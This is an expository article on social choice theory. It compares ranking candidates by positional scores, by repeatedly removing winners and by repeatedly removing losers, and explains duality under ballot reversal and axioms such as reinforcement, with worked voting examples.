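# Ranking candidates by score, by removing winners and by removing losers

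## Three ways to turn scores into a full ranking

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same candidates into one. A hiring committee faces this task when each member has ranked the applicants and the department needs a single list. Judges of a sports competition and search engines that merge the results of several others face it too. Social choice theory, the field between economics and computer science that studies collective decisions, treats all of these as elections. The voters are the people or systems that supply the rankings, and the candidates are the applicants, athletes or web pages.

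Most familiar voting rules only pick a winner. A full ranking also shows who gets the job if the first choice declines, and who finishes last. Positional scoring, an old and simple method, gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and adds them up. One way to turn these scores into a ranking is to sort the candidates by total. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) compares this with two other methods. The first puts the highest-scoring candidate at the top, recounts the ballots without that candidate, and repeats to fill the ranking from the top down. The second puts the lowest-scoring candidate at the bottom, recounts, and repeats from the bottom up. The three methods can produce three different rankings from the same ballots and points.

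### Ballots, points and majorities

Here, a ballot ranks all the candidates from best to worst with no ties, so a>c>b means a first, c second and b last. A profile is the list of all the voters' ballots. None of the rules below depends on which voter cast which ballot, so we can describe a profile by the number of voters who cast each ballot, such as 5 voters a>c>b, 4 voters b>c>a and 3 voters c>b>a.

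A scoring vector fixes what each place on a ballot is worth. With m candidates it is a list of m numbers (s1, s2, …, sm). A candidate's score is s1 times the number of ballots that have it first, plus s2 times the number that have it second, and so on down to last place. Most of the theory concerns these vectors:

- Plurality, (1, 0, …, 0), counts first places.
- Veto, (0, …, 0, −1), takes off a point for every last place, so the candidate with the fewest last places scores highest. Some authors call it anti-plurality.
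- Borda, (m−1, m−2, …, 0), spaces the points evenly.

Adding the same constant to every entry of a vector, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, changes the totals but not their order. Authors therefore use different vectors for the same rule. Boehmer and colleagues let Borda points run from m down to 1, and Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, gives one point for every place except the last under veto.

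If last place is worth 0 points, a ballot gives a candidate one Borda point for each rival ranked below it. A candidate's Borda score is therefore the total number of votes it would receive in one-on-one contests against each of its rivals.

In a head-to-head comparison, x beats y if more than half of the voters rank x above y. A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate that beats every other candidate, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other candidate. An election may have neither. For example, if three voters have the rankings a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one, so every candidate wins one comparison and loses one.

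The swap distance, or Kendall tau distance, between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite order. It is 1 between a>b>c and a>c>b, and 3, the maximum for three candidates, between a>b>c and its reverse, c>b>a. With m candidates the maximum is m(m−1)/2.

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots. Placing x above y adds one to this total for each voter who prefers y, so every pair adds at least the size of its minority. If the head-to-head majorities form an order without a cycle, that order adds only the minimum for every pair, and no ranking can have a smaller total. If the majorities do form a cycle, every ranking must go against some of them, and Kemeny's rule picks the one where doing so adds the least to the total.

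Kemeny's rule is the standard against which the scoring methods are compared, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose there is a true order of the candidates, and each voter reports a noisy copy of it, getting any given pair wrong with the same probability, below one half. The Kemeny ranking is then the most likely true order. But finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of candidates. Three candidates can be ordered in six ways and ten in 3,628,800, and a university ranking all its applicants has many more than ten. Checking that a published ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard too. Boehmer and colleagues stress this last point, because an unsuccessful applicant or a journalist cannot audit such a result, whereas anyone with the ballots can redo points and recounts.

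### The three families

A one-shot scoring rule computes every candidate's score once, in the original profile, and sorts the candidates by score. A ranking is a possible output if and only if it places each candidate above all candidates with strictly lower scores.

A sequential-winner rule works from the top down:

1. Compute the scores of all the candidates still on the ballots.
2. Give the highest scorer the best place that is still free in the output ranking.
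3. Delete that candidate from every ballot, so that everyone below it moves up a place.
4. Go back to step 1 with the shorter ballots, until no candidate is left.

A sequential-loser rule uses the same procedure but fills the ranking from the bottom up. It puts the candidate with the lowest score in the lowest open place, removes that candidate, recomputes the scores of the rest and repeats. The last remaining candidate takes first place.

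Ballots get shorter as candidates are deleted, so a sequential rule needs a scoring vector for every number of candidates. Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points with four candidates, and 2, 1 and 0 after one deletion. A deletion can change the scores a lot. Under plurality, a ballot whose first choice has been deleted counts for its next remaining choice. These ballots come from the weakest candidate's supporters in a sequential-loser rule, and from the strongest candidate's supporters in a sequential-winner rule, where voters whose favourite has already been placed help decide who comes next.

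Three vectors and three families make nine rules. The sequential-loser rules are the ones with established names, because people have long used them to elect a single winner:

- Instant runoff is the version with plurality scores. Delemazure and Peters (2024) describe it round by round: find the candidate for whom the fewest voters currently vote, eliminate it, and let each voter's vote go to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. Much of the computer science literature calls this rule STV, for single transferable vote, a name that elsewhere usually means a related method for filling several seats.
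- Coombs' rule is the version with veto scores. It eliminates the candidate with the most last places, and Lederer calls it Veto Runoff.
- Baldwin's rule is the version with Borda scores.

The sequential-winner rules have no traditional names and go by sequential plurality, sequential veto and sequential Borda.

When only two candidates remain, all three vectors rank them by majority vote, because the candidate with more first places also has fewer last places and more Borda points. With three candidates, a sequential-winner rule therefore uses its scores only to choose who comes first, and a majority vote orders the other two. A sequential-loser rule uses its scores only to choose who comes last, and a majority vote orders the top two.

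### One profile, nine rules

Take the 12 voters from above:

- 5 voters: a>c>b
- 4 voters: b>c>a
- 3 voters: c>b>a

Lederer uses this profile to illustrate four of the nine rules. The other five are just as quick to work out.

In head-to-head contests, seven voters prefer b to a and five prefer a to b. Seven prefer c to a, and eight prefer c to b because the five supporters of a rank c second. So c beats both rivals and is the Condorcet winner, a loses to both and is the Condorcet loser, and the majority order is c>b>a. Kemeny's rule selects that order, which has 5+5+4 = 14 disagreements with the voters' pairwise preferences.

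Under plurality, a has 5 first places, b has 4 and c has 3. The one-shot rule sorts the candidates by these counts and returns a>b>c, the reverse of the majority order. This ranking has 22 disagreements with the votes, the most of all six possible rankings.

Sequential plurality also first puts a on top, with its 5 first places. It then deletes a, and the five ballots that had a first now have c first. The recount gives c 8 first places and b 4, so the result is a>c>b. The recount corrects the order of b and c, but a keeps its top position from the first round.

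Instant runoff fills the ranking from the bottom. Candidate c has the fewest first places and drops out. Its three ballots pass to b, which then leads a by 7 to 5, so the final order is b>a>c. This time the recount corrects the order of a and b. The Condorcet winner, c, still finishes last because too few voters ranked it first, even though every voter ranked it first or second.

So the three plurality rules return three different orders, none of which has c on top.

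The veto rules count last places. Candidate a has 7, b has 5 and c has none, so ranking by these counts gives c>b>a directly. Sequential veto puts c first and then compares a with b, which b wins by 7 to 5. Coombs' rule removes a first and then compares b with c, which c wins by 8 to 4. Both also give c>b>a.

With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the Borda scores are 5×2 = 10 for a, 4×2 + 3×1 = 11 for b, and 5×1 + 4×1 + 3×2 = 15 for c. Adding up each candidate's head-to-head votes gives the same scores; c, for example, gets 7 votes against a and 8 against b. Ranking all the candidates at once by these scores gives c>b>a. Sequential Borda ranks c first and removes it, and then b beats a. Baldwin's rule removes a, which has the lowest score, and then c beats b. Both methods also give c>b>a.

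| Scores | One-shot | Removing winners | Removing losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a>b>c | a>c>b | b>a>c (instant runoff) |
| Veto | c>b>a | c>b>a | c>b>a (Coombs) |
| Borda | c>b>a | c>b>a | c>b>a (Baldwin) |

Five voters rank candidate a first and everyone else ranks it last, so this profile is unfavorable to rules that look only at first places. The table is not enough to reject plurality, or to conclude that the choice of family matters only for plurality.

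### Where Borda's versions part

In a smaller profile, 3 voters rank a>b>c and 2 rank b>c>a. The majority prefers a to b and a to c, both by 3 to 2, and all five voters prefer b to c. The majority order is therefore a>b>c, so this is also the Kemeny ranking.

The Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so one-shot Borda returns b>a>c. Sequential Borda ranks b first and removes it, then ranks a above c by 3 points to 2, which again gives b>a>c. Baldwin's rule instead ranks c last, because it has the lowest score, and removes it. In the recount a has 3 points and b has 2, so the result is a>b>c.

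The head-to-head contests explain why. Of b's 7 points, 5 come from its contest with c and 2 from its contest with a. Of a's 6 points, 3 come from each contest. Candidate b leads only because it beats c by a wider margin than a does. Baldwin's rule removes c from the ballots before determining first place, which eliminates b's advantage. The other two Borda rules determine first place while c is still on the ballots.

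The veto rules split in the same way. Candidate c has 3 last places, a has 2 and b has none, so one-shot veto and sequential veto return b>a>c. Coombs' rule deletes c, which leaves b last on three of the five ballots, and returns a>b>c. All three plurality rules return a>b>c, so on this profile plurality, unlike veto, follows the majority under all three methods.

Which ranking is better depends on what one wants from it. Three of the five voters prefer a to b, and the presence of c, which no voter prefers to b, seems a poor reason to overrule them. But b is first or second on every ballot, while two voters put a last. Someone who takes these positions as evidence of how strongly voters feel will be content with b>a>c.

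### When scores tie

If two candidates tie for the highest or lowest score in a round, the definitions above allow either choice. A rule therefore outputs the set of all rankings these choices can produce. This set usually contains one ranking but can contain many.

Boehmer and colleagues give an example with 7 voters: 3 for a>b>c, 2 for b>c>a and 2 for c>b>a. One-shot plurality puts a first with 3 first places and leaves b and c tied with 2 each, so it selects both a>b>c and a>c>b. Sequential plurality also puts a first, but in the recount without a, b beats c by 5 to 2, so it selects only a>b>c.

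The same tie has a much larger effect on instant runoff, where either b or c can be eliminated first. If c is eliminated, its two ballots pass to b, b beats a by 4 to 3, and the result is b>a>c. If b is eliminated, its two ballots pass to c, c beats a by 4 to 3, and the result is c>a>b. The tie-break therefore decides whether b finishes first or last, even though b would beat both rivals head to head.

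In a one-shot rule, a tie-break affects only the tied candidates, but in a sequential rule it determines who is removed next and so affects every later recount. A candidate who lost under one tie-break has good reason to ask whether another would have ranked them higher, but answering that question is NP-hard for all six sequential rules.

Recounts can also narrow the choice when the voters are evenly divided. With one voter each for a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, all the candidates have the same score under every vector, so the one-shot rules select all six rankings. A sequential rule, whether it removes winners or losers, can remove any candidate in the first round, and a two-to-one majority then decides the order of the other two. It therefore selects only a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, which are also the three Kemeny rankings.

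Ties can also occur when all voters agree. Suppose every voter ranks a>b>c>d. Under plurality, b, c and d all have zero first places, so one-shot plurality selects all six rankings with a on top. Instant runoff selects the same six because it can remove b, c and d in any order. Sequential plurality selects only a>b>c>d, because b has every first place once a is removed, and c has every first place once b is removed. With veto scores, sequential veto selects all six rankings with d at the bottom, because a, b and c have no last places. Coombs' rule removes d, then c, then b, so it selects only a>b>c>d. The results are reversed because sequential plurality and Coombs' rule are the same procedure with the ballots and the result reversed. All three Borda rules select only a>b>c>d.

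### Where the rules come from

One-shot scoring goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval officer who proposed evenly spaced points for electing members of the Academy of Sciences. The modern study of using scores to produce full rankings began with John Smith's 1973 article in *Econometrica* and a 1977 paper by Arthur Levenglick.

In 1882 the mathematician Edward Nanson described an elimination method to the Royal Society of Victoria, in Melbourne, that computes Borda scores, drops every candidate at or below the average, and repeats. In 1926 Joseph Baldwin published the version that drops only the lowest scorer each time, though Nanson had already noted that a debating society at Trinity College, Cambridge, was using it. Writers have confused the two ever since, but they can elect different candidates. With 14 voters for a>b>c, 7 for b>c>a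 and 11 for c>a>b, the Borda scores are 39, 28 and 29, and the average is 32. Nanson's method drops b and c together and elects a. Baldwin's drops only b, after which c beats a by 18 to 14. Nanson's method can also fail to produce a full ranking, because it doesn't order candidates dropped in the same round. In the 12-voter profile the average is 12, so it would drop a and b together.

Elimination by last places is named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs, for his 1964 book *A Theory of Data*. Instant runoff is the most widely used of these methods in public elections, and Australians elect their House of Representatives with it. Theorists began to treat these methods as one class rather late. In their 2014 paper *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer studied elimination by any scoring rule and asked which properties distinguish this class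 from other voting rules. Vincent Merlin had worked on scoring runoffs in an unpublished 1996 manuscript.

Boehmer and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had formally studied sequential-winner rules, which build a ranking by repeatedly removing the winner. That holds for scores based on ballot positions, but the broader idea of ranking by repeated choice is older. Bouyssou (2004), in *Monotonicity of ‘ranking by choosing’*, examined procedures that use the results of pairwise contests to choose the best candidates, set them aside as the top class, choose again from the rest, and so on. He asked how far methods designed for choosing still make sense when they are repeated to build a ranking. Boehmer and colleagues suggest removing winners to decide, among other uses, the order in which an employer should make job offers and the order of names on a party's election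 list.

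## How reversing the ballots turns plurality rules into veto rules

Each sequential-winner rule gives the same ranking as reversing every ballot, eliminating losers with a suitably changed scoring vector, and then reversing the resulting ranking. The matching elimination rule is Coombs' rule for sequential plurality and instant runoff for sequential veto. Boehmer and colleagues use this equivalence to transfer theorems and complexity results between the two families of rules.

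### The dual vector

The reverse of the ballot a>c>b is b>c>a, and reversing every ballot in a profile gives the reverse profile. With m candidates, the candidate in place i on a ballot moves to place m−i+1, so first becomes last and second becomes second to last.

The dual s* of a scoring vector s is the vector written backwards with every sign changed:

s*_i = −s_(m−i+1)

Taking the dual of a score vector means reversing its order and changing the sign of every score. With four candidates, plurality is (1, 0, 0, 0). Reversal alone gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which would reward last places. Changing the sign as well gives (0, 0, 0, −1), which is veto. The same two steps turn veto back into plurality, because taking the dual twice always restores the original vector.

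Borda is its own dual up to a constant. With four candidates, its vector is (3, 2, 1, 0) and its dual is (0, −1, −2, −3). Adding 3 to every entry of the dual gives (3, 2, 1, 0) again and leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. Authors who scale their vectors so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0 add 1 to every entry of the dual, which removes the minus signs. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) writes the dual this way, as (1−s_m, …, 1−s_1).

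Vectors between plurality and veto have duals too. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov, 2019) studies vectors with one parameter p. Last place is worth 0, the place above it 1, and each further step up is p times as large as the step below it. With p = 2 and four candidates, the points are 7, 3, 1 and 0. The dual is (0, −1, −3, −7), or 7, 6, 4 and 0 after adding 7. These are four times the points for p = 1/2. In general, the dual of p is 1/p. Borda is the case p = 1. A large p puts nearly all the weight on first place, as plurality does, and a p close to 0 puts it on avoiding last place, as veto does.

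Borda is its own dual, and so is any other scoring vector in which the points for place i and place m−i+1 add up to the same number for every i. With three candidates this forces evenly spaced points, but with four it also allows (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives a point to each candidate in the top half of a ballot.

### Why the identity holds

A candidate in place i of a ballot earns s_i points. On the reversed ballot it is in place m−i+1, where the dual vector s* gives it −s_i points. This holds for every ballot, so a candidate's total under s* on the reverse profile is minus its total under s on the original profile. In the 12-voter profile of the previous section, a, b and c have 5, 4 and 3 first places. These become last places on the reversed ballots, so the veto scores are −5, −4 and −3.

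Sorting candidates by their negated totals reverses their order, so a one-shot rule's ranking on a profile is the reverse of the ranking that the one-shot rule for the dual vector gives on the reverse profile.

For the sequential rules, run two procedures side by side:

1. On the original ballots, find the candidate with the highest score under s and put it first.
2. On the reversed ballots, find the candidate with the lowest score under s* and put it last. Because every total has only changed sign, this is the same candidate.
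3. Delete it from both sets of ballots. Deleting a candidate and then reversing gives the same ballots as reversing and then deleting, so the two shorter profiles are again reverses of each other.
4. Repeat with the vectors for one candidate fewer.

The first procedure fills its ranking from the top, and the second places the same candidates in the same order from the bottom, so their final rankings are opposite. Ties do not affect this, because the candidates who share the highest score in the first procedure share the lowest in the second, which leaves the same choices in both. A ranking is therefore an output of the sequential-winner rule for s if and only if its reverse is an output of the sequential-loser rule for s* on the reverse profile.

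Lederer uses the identity to define the reverse of any rule, which reverses the ballots, applies the original rule, and reverses every ranking it returns. Coombs' rule and sequential plurality are the reverses of each other.

### The pairs on the 12-voter profile

The reverse of the 12-voter profile is:

- 5 voters: b>c>a
- 4 voters: a>c>b
- 3 voters: a>b>c

Candidate a now has 5 last places, b has 4 and c has 3, so one-shot veto returns c>b>a. Coombs' rule removes a, after which b beats c by 8 to 4, and the result is b>c>a. Sequential veto puts c first and then ranks a above b by 7 to 5, which gives c>a>b. Each ranking is the reverse of the one its partner rule returned on the original ballots.

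| Rule on the original ballots | Output | Partner on the reversed ballots | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot plurality | a>b>c | One-shot veto | c>b>a |
| Sequential plurality | a>c>b | Coombs' rule | b>c>a |
| Instant runoff | b>a>c | Sequential veto | c>a>b |
| One-shot Borda | c>b>a | One-shot Borda | a>b>c |
| Sequential Borda | c>b>a | Baldwin's rule | a>b>c |

Reversing the ballots changes both the scores and the end from which a rule fills the ranking. Instant runoff therefore pairs with sequential veto rather than with Coombs' rule, which counts last places instead of first places but still eliminates losers, as instant runoff does.

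### Using the same rule on reversed ballots

Kondratev and colleagues retell a story from a 2003 paper by Donald Saari and Steven Barney. In a university department's election, voters ranked three candidates from best to worst, but the chair expected worst to best and so counted the ballots upside down. After the mistake came to light, a second count produced the same winner, so the same candidate had come out as both the best and the worst.

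The identity doesn't rule this out, because it requires changing the rule as well as reversing the ballots, and the chair used the same rule for both counts. Reversal symmetry, which Saari introduced in 1994, requires a single rule to reverse its output when every voter's ranking is reversed. A one-shot scoring rule satisfies this condition exactly when its vector is its own dual up to a constant, so one-shot Borda satisfies it, but one-shot plurality and one-shot veto don't.

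Malkevitch's *Election* gives an example in which plurality produces the same result on a profile and on its reverse, with 7, 4 and 3 first places for the three candidates both times. Only one profile of 14 voters fits these counts: 3 voters a>b>c, 4 voters a>c>b, 4 voters b>c>a and 3 voters c>b>a. Reversing every ballot gives the same profile back, so each of the nine rules gives the same result on both. Plurality returns a>b>c and veto returns the opposite ranking, c>b>a, even though every head-to-head comparison is a 7–7 tie and every candidate has a Borda score of 14.

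One might expect all three Borda rules to be symmetric under reversal, given that the Borda vector is its own dual. The sequential ones aren't, since reversal still exchanges removing winners for removing losers. Take 11 voters:

- 5 voters: a>b>c
- 4 voters: b>c>a
- 2 voters: c>a>b

The Borda scores are 12 for a, 13 for b and 8 for c. Baldwin's rule removes c, and a beats b 7 to 4, giving a>b>c. On the reversed ballots, the scores are 10 for a, 9 for b and 14 for c. Baldwin's rule removes b, and a beats c 6 to 5, giving a>c>b. Candidate a wins both times, as in the story of the department chair.

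This breaks even the weaker form of reversal symmetry for rules that elect one winner, which *Split Cycle* (2020) defines as requiring that a sole winner not win again when all the ballots are reversed. Sequential Borda meets this requirement because its winner is the one-shot Borda winner, whose score becomes the lowest on the reversed ballots. But it fails the condition on full rankings. By the identity, it outputs b>c>a (the reverse of a>c>b) on the original 11 ballots and c>b>a (the reverse of a>b>c) on the reversed ballots, and these two rankings aren't opposites.

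Partner rules can also rank the same candidate very differently. In the example, Baldwin's rule puts a first and sequential Borda puts a last on the same 11 ballots.

### How axioms carry over

An axiom in social choice is a condition one may want a rule to satisfy on every profile. If a rule satisfies an axiom, its reverse satisfies the same axiom with top and bottom swapped throughout.

Many axioms don't mention the top or bottom of a ranking, so the reversal leaves them unchanged. Anonymity requires a rule to treat all voters equally, and neutrality requires it to treat all candidates equally. Both still hold because turning every ballot upside down favours no voter and no candidate. A rule that copies majority rankings, meaning that it returns the exact ranking submitted by more than half of the voters, also keeps this property. Suppose more than half submit a>c>b. Then more than half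 of the reversed ballots read b>c>a, the rule returns b>c>a, and the final reversal restores a>c>b. Coombs' rule copies majority rankings, so sequential plurality does too.

Other axioms apply to one end of the ranking. Independence at the bottom requires that deleting the last-ranked candidate leave the order of the rest unchanged. Instant runoff satisfies it by construction. The candidate that sequential veto ranks first is the one that instant runoff ranks last on the reversed ballots. Deleting that candidate therefore leaves the order of the others unchanged, so sequential veto satisfies independence at the top.

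| If a rule has this property | its reverse has this one |
|---|---|
| Anonymity, neutrality | The same |
| Copies a majority ranking | The same |
| Independence at the top | Independence at the bottom |
| Always puts a Condorcet winner first | Always puts a Condorcet loser last |
| Never puts last a candidate with more than 1/m of the first places | Never puts first a candidate with more than 1/m of the last places |

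The fourth row holds because a candidate that beats every rival on the original ballots loses to every rival on the reversed ones.

Reversal changes some axioms. One version of independence of clones applies to groups of candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. If such a group is replaced by a single candidate, that candidate must take the place of the group's *highest* member. After reversal, it must take the place of the *lowest* member.

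Uniqueness results also carry over. Suppose that instant runoff is the only rule satisfying some list of axioms, and that a rule g satisfies the reversed axioms. Then the reverse of g satisfies the original axioms, so it must be instant runoff, and g must be the reverse of instant runoff, which is sequential veto. Boehmer and colleagues used this argument to derive a characterization of all sequential-winner rules from Freeman, Brill and Conitzer's characterization of elimination rules, and Lederer derived results on the two sequential veto-based rules from results on instant runoff and sequential plurality. A program for one rule can also compute its reverse if the input and output are reversed. Plurality and veto swap roles in the same way in the findings on computational complexity and in the simulations.

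### Partners on the same ballots

An actual election has only one set of ballots, and the identity doesn't imply that paired rules will agree on it. In the 12-voter profile, candidate a is first under sequential plurality and last under Coombs' rule, and c is last under instant runoff and first under sequential veto. The two rules in each pair use opposite ends of the same ballots, which can hold quite different information.

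Berker and colleagues offer a way to choose between plurality and veto by testing which end of the ballots is more informative. Their method splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to both groups, and selects the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. In one of their examples, equal numbers of voters submit a>b>c, a>c>b and b>c>a. The first places are split 2:1:0 between a, b and c, but each candidate has the same number of last places. Counting a tie as half a disagreement, the two plurality rankings differ on at most 1.3125 pairs on average when each group has two or more voters, whereas the two veto rankings differ on at least 1.5. The method therefore selects plurality. Berker and colleagues prove that when all the ballots are reversed, their method switches to the dual rule, here veto. This is a good argument against treating either rule as better in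 general. First places are more informative if voters think hard about their favourite and fill in the rest carelessly, but last places are more informative if a panel is mainly good at spotting unsuitable applicants.

A candidate who is first on more than half of the ballots always wins under instant runoff, because their share of first places can only grow as others drop out. Reversing the ballots gives the corresponding guarantee for sequential veto, that a candidate who is last on more than half of the ballots always finishes last. The instant runoff guarantee is more useful for filling a single office, while the sequential veto guarantee is more useful to a committee that must cut the weakest proposal from a list.

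Sequential veto ranks candidates from the top down, while instant runoff ranks them from the bottom up. Sequential veto picks its winner in the first round, so it is equivalent to one-shot veto for filling one post, and its recounts only order the remaining candidates. Instant runoff settles only last place in the first round and needs the remaining rounds to find a winner. Reversing the ballots therefore turns a theorem about how well instant runoff's recounts choose winners into one about how well sequential veto's recounts choose losers.

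Finally, the identity assumes that every ballot ranks every candidate. A voter who lists three favourites out of ten candidates has a clear first choice but no last choice, and there is no single way to reverse such a ballot. Plurality-based rules can use it, at least until all three favourites have been removed. Veto-based rules need some convention for the seven candidates the voter left out, and their results depend partly on that convention.

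## What the theorems say about deleting candidates and merging electorates

Sequential rules handle a candidate dropping out after the count better than one-shot rules do, but they handle ballots that arrive later less well. Kemeny's rule handles both but is hard to compute.

### Deleting a candidate

Independence at the top requires that deleting the first-ranked candidate leave the order of the others unchanged, and independence at the bottom requires the same for the last-ranked candidate. If a rule returns several tied rankings, removing the first or last candidate from any of them must give one of the rankings that the rule returns on the ballots without that candidate.

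Every sequential-winner rule satisfies independence at the top by construction, because it ranks the remaining candidates as an election without the winner would. The same holds for each later winner, so if the first three people on an employer's list drop out, the rest of the list is the ranking that a vote without them would have produced. Sequential-loser rules give the corresponding guarantee when candidates are removed from the bottom.

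One-shot rules in general give neither guarantee. In the 12-voter profile (5 a>c>b, 4 b>c>a, 3 c>b>a), one-shot plurality returns a>b>c, but removing either a or c reverses the order of the other two. If a drops out, its five ballots pass to c, which beats b by 8 to 4. If c drops out, its three ballots pass to b, which beats a by 7 to 5.

Borda scores don't prevent this. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, compares rules on a profile of seven voters:

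- 3 voters: a>b>c>d
- 2 voters: b>c>d>a
- 2 voters: c>d>a>b

The Borda scores are 13 for c, 12 for b, 11 for a and 6 for d, so one-shot Borda returns c>b>a>d. Every voter ranks c above d, yet deleting d leaves a with 8 points, b with 7 and c with 6, which reverses the order of those three. Four ballots rank d between c and a, and on each of them d added a point to c's lead over a. Deleting a winner can have the same effect. If all seven ballots are reversed, d wins, and deleting it changes the order of the other three from a>b>c to c>b>a.

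These reversals occur only if someone recounts the points after a candidate is removed. Lederer's 2024 paper defines one-shot rules so that the points always come from the full ballots, even when some candidates are no longer available, and under that definition the order never changes. A department that moves down its list when its first choice declines does the same. The drawback is that the result then depends on when a candidate withdraws. For example, a gets the job if d withdraws the day before the vote, but c gets it if d withdraws the day after.

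Each sequential rule guarantees that the remaining candidates keep their order only when candidates are deleted from one particular end of the ranking. Sequential plurality ranks the 12-voter profile a>c>b, but deleting b, which is last, puts c above a by 7 votes to 5. Instant runoff ranks the same profile b>a>c, and deleting b, which is first, puts c above a by the same majority. None of the six sequential rules provides the guarantee at both ends.

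Kemeny's rule keeps the order of the remaining candidates when the first-place candidate is deleted. Once a candidate is in first place, its contribution to the total swap distance is the same whatever the order of the others, so that order must itself have the smallest total distance from the shortened ballots. The same argument works for deleting the last-place candidate, and for keeping only a block of neighbouring candidates in the ranking.

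No rule that orders any two candidates by majority can preserve the order of the rest under every deletion, including deletions from the middle of the ranking. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If every deletion left the remaining order unchanged, the ranking of all three would have to agree with all three majorities, which is impossible. Arrow's impossibility theorem, the 1951 result by the economist Kenneth Arrow that began modern social choice theory, holds for a similar reason. Independence at the top and at the bottom are versions of his condition that irrelevant alternatives should not matter, weak enough for reasonable rules to satisfy.

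Whether independence at the top or at the bottom matters more depends on which candidates are likely to be added or removed. Lederer's 2026 paper on sequential rules recommends independence at the top for hiring, where the best applicant may be unavailable. For ranking AI models on several benchmarks, it recommends independence at the bottom, so that adding a few bad models cannot reorder the good ones.

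### Candidates everyone ranks first or last

No one-shot rule preserves the order of the remaining candidates under every deletion, but some preserve it when the deleted candidate is first on every ballot or last on every ballot. Kondratev and colleagues require only these two conditions. They lead to the geometric scoring vectors introduced above, in which each step up the ballot is worth p times the step below it.

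The case p = 2 with four candidates shows why these vectors work. The points are 7, 3, 1 and 0. If one candidate is first on every ballot, the others share the places worth 3, 1 and 0. Those are the points for three candidates, so recounting without the winner gives the others the same totals. If one candidate is last on every ballot, the others share the places worth 7, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each value and halving gives 3, 1 and 0 again, which doesn't change the order of the candidates.

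The converse follows from the gaps between the scores for neighbouring places, which are 4, 2 and 1 in this example. Deleting a unanimous winner removes the top gap, and deleting a unanimous loser removes the bottom gap. Both remaining lists of gaps must be proportional to the gaps in the vector for one candidate fewer, so they must be proportional to each other. Every gap must therefore be the same multiple of the next. With three candidates, any choice of gaps works, since deleting one candidate leaves a plain majority vote between two. That choice determines p, which determines the vector for every larger number of candidates.

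Borda belongs to this family, but plurality does not. Under plurality, if one candidate is first on every ballot, all the others tie with zero points, whereas a recount without that candidate would usually separate them. As p grows, the family's rule approaches the usual order of an Olympic medal table, which compares first places, then second places among those still tied, and so on.

Borda's guarantee is narrow. It did not apply in the seven-voter example because, although every voter ranked d below c, some did not rank d last. Five judges may well all agree on the best or worst entry, but thousands of voters almost never will.

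### Merging two electorates

Suppose two branches of a society rank the same candidates, count separately, and then pool their ballots. Reinforcement requires that if the two counts share any output rankings, the pooled count must return exactly the shared ones. If f(R) is the set of rankings that a rule f returns on profile R, and R+R′ is the pooled profile, the condition is f(R+R′) = f(R) ∩ f(R′) whenever f(R) and f(R′) overlap.

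One-shot rules satisfy reinforcement because scores add. If both branches return a ranking, then wherever it places x above y, x scores at least as high as y in each branch and therefore in the pool, so the pooled count returns it too. A ranking that one branch does not return must put some x above a y that scores higher in that branch. The shared ranking has y above x, so y scores at least as high as x in the other branch. This puts y strictly ahead in the pool, so the pooled count excludes the ranking with x above y. Kemeny's rule also satisfies reinforcement, because swap distances add too.

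Sequential rules fail it, and seven voters are enough to show this for sequential plurality. The first branch has two voters:

- 1 voter: a>b>c
- 1 voter: b>a>c

The second has five:

- 2 voters: a>c>b
- 2 voters: b>a>c
- 1 voter: c>a>b

In the first branch a and b tie for first place, and both voters rank c last, so the rule returns a>b>c and b>a>c. In the second branch a and b tie again, with two first places each. If a is placed first, c beats b by 3 to 2, which gives a>c>b. If b is placed first, a beats c by 4 to 1, which gives b>a>c. The only ranking the branches share is b>a>c.

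In the pool, a and b have three first places each, so they are still tied. Putting b first leads to b>a>c as before. Putting a first leaves b and c, and b now beats c by 4 to 3, so the rule also returns a>b>c. Reinforcement would exclude that ranking, because the second branch did not return it.

The problem comes from the rankings that start with a. The branches disagree about who should follow a, but this doesn't affect first place, which is tied in both branches and stays tied in the pool. A sequential rule decides each round separately, so a poor fit in a later round can't count against an earlier choice.

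Lederer's 2026 paper proves that this happens for every scoring vector. With three candidates, the proof uses one branch with one voter each for a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, where every sequential-winner rule returns exactly those three rankings. The other branch has ten voters, with two casting each ballot that starts with a, two casting each that starts with b, and one casting each that starts with c. There the rule returns a>b>c and b>a>c, so the only ranking the branches share is a>b>c. But when the branches are pooled, a and b have the same number of first, second and last places. They therefore tie under any scoring vector, and the rule must also return a ranking with b on top. Reversing all the ballots gives the counterexample for sequential-loser rules.

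### A published claim and its correction

Boehmer and colleagues stated in their 2023 conference paper that all the rules they studied satisfy reinforcement. According to Lederer, the 2026 journal version reports that the sequential rules fail it, but does not explain the change. Lederer then gave the proof just described, along with a positive result close to the original claim.

That result concerns quasi-reinforcement, which imposes the same requirement only when every output of one branch is also an output of the other: if f(R) ⊆ f(R′), then f(R+R′) = f(R). All sequential-winner and sequential-loser rules satisfy this. For a sequential-winner rule, if the first branch returns a ranking, the second does too. Each candidate in that ranking is then a top scorer of its round in both branches, and hence in the pool, so the pooled count returns the ranking. A ranking that the first branch does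 not return can be compared with the first branch's output that agrees with it for the longest stretch from the top. In the first round where they differ, the output's candidate has a strictly higher score in the first branch, because a tie would have allowed a longer match. It also has at least as high a score in the second branch, because that branch returns the same output. Its pooled score is therefore strictly higher, so the pooled count does not return the other ranking.

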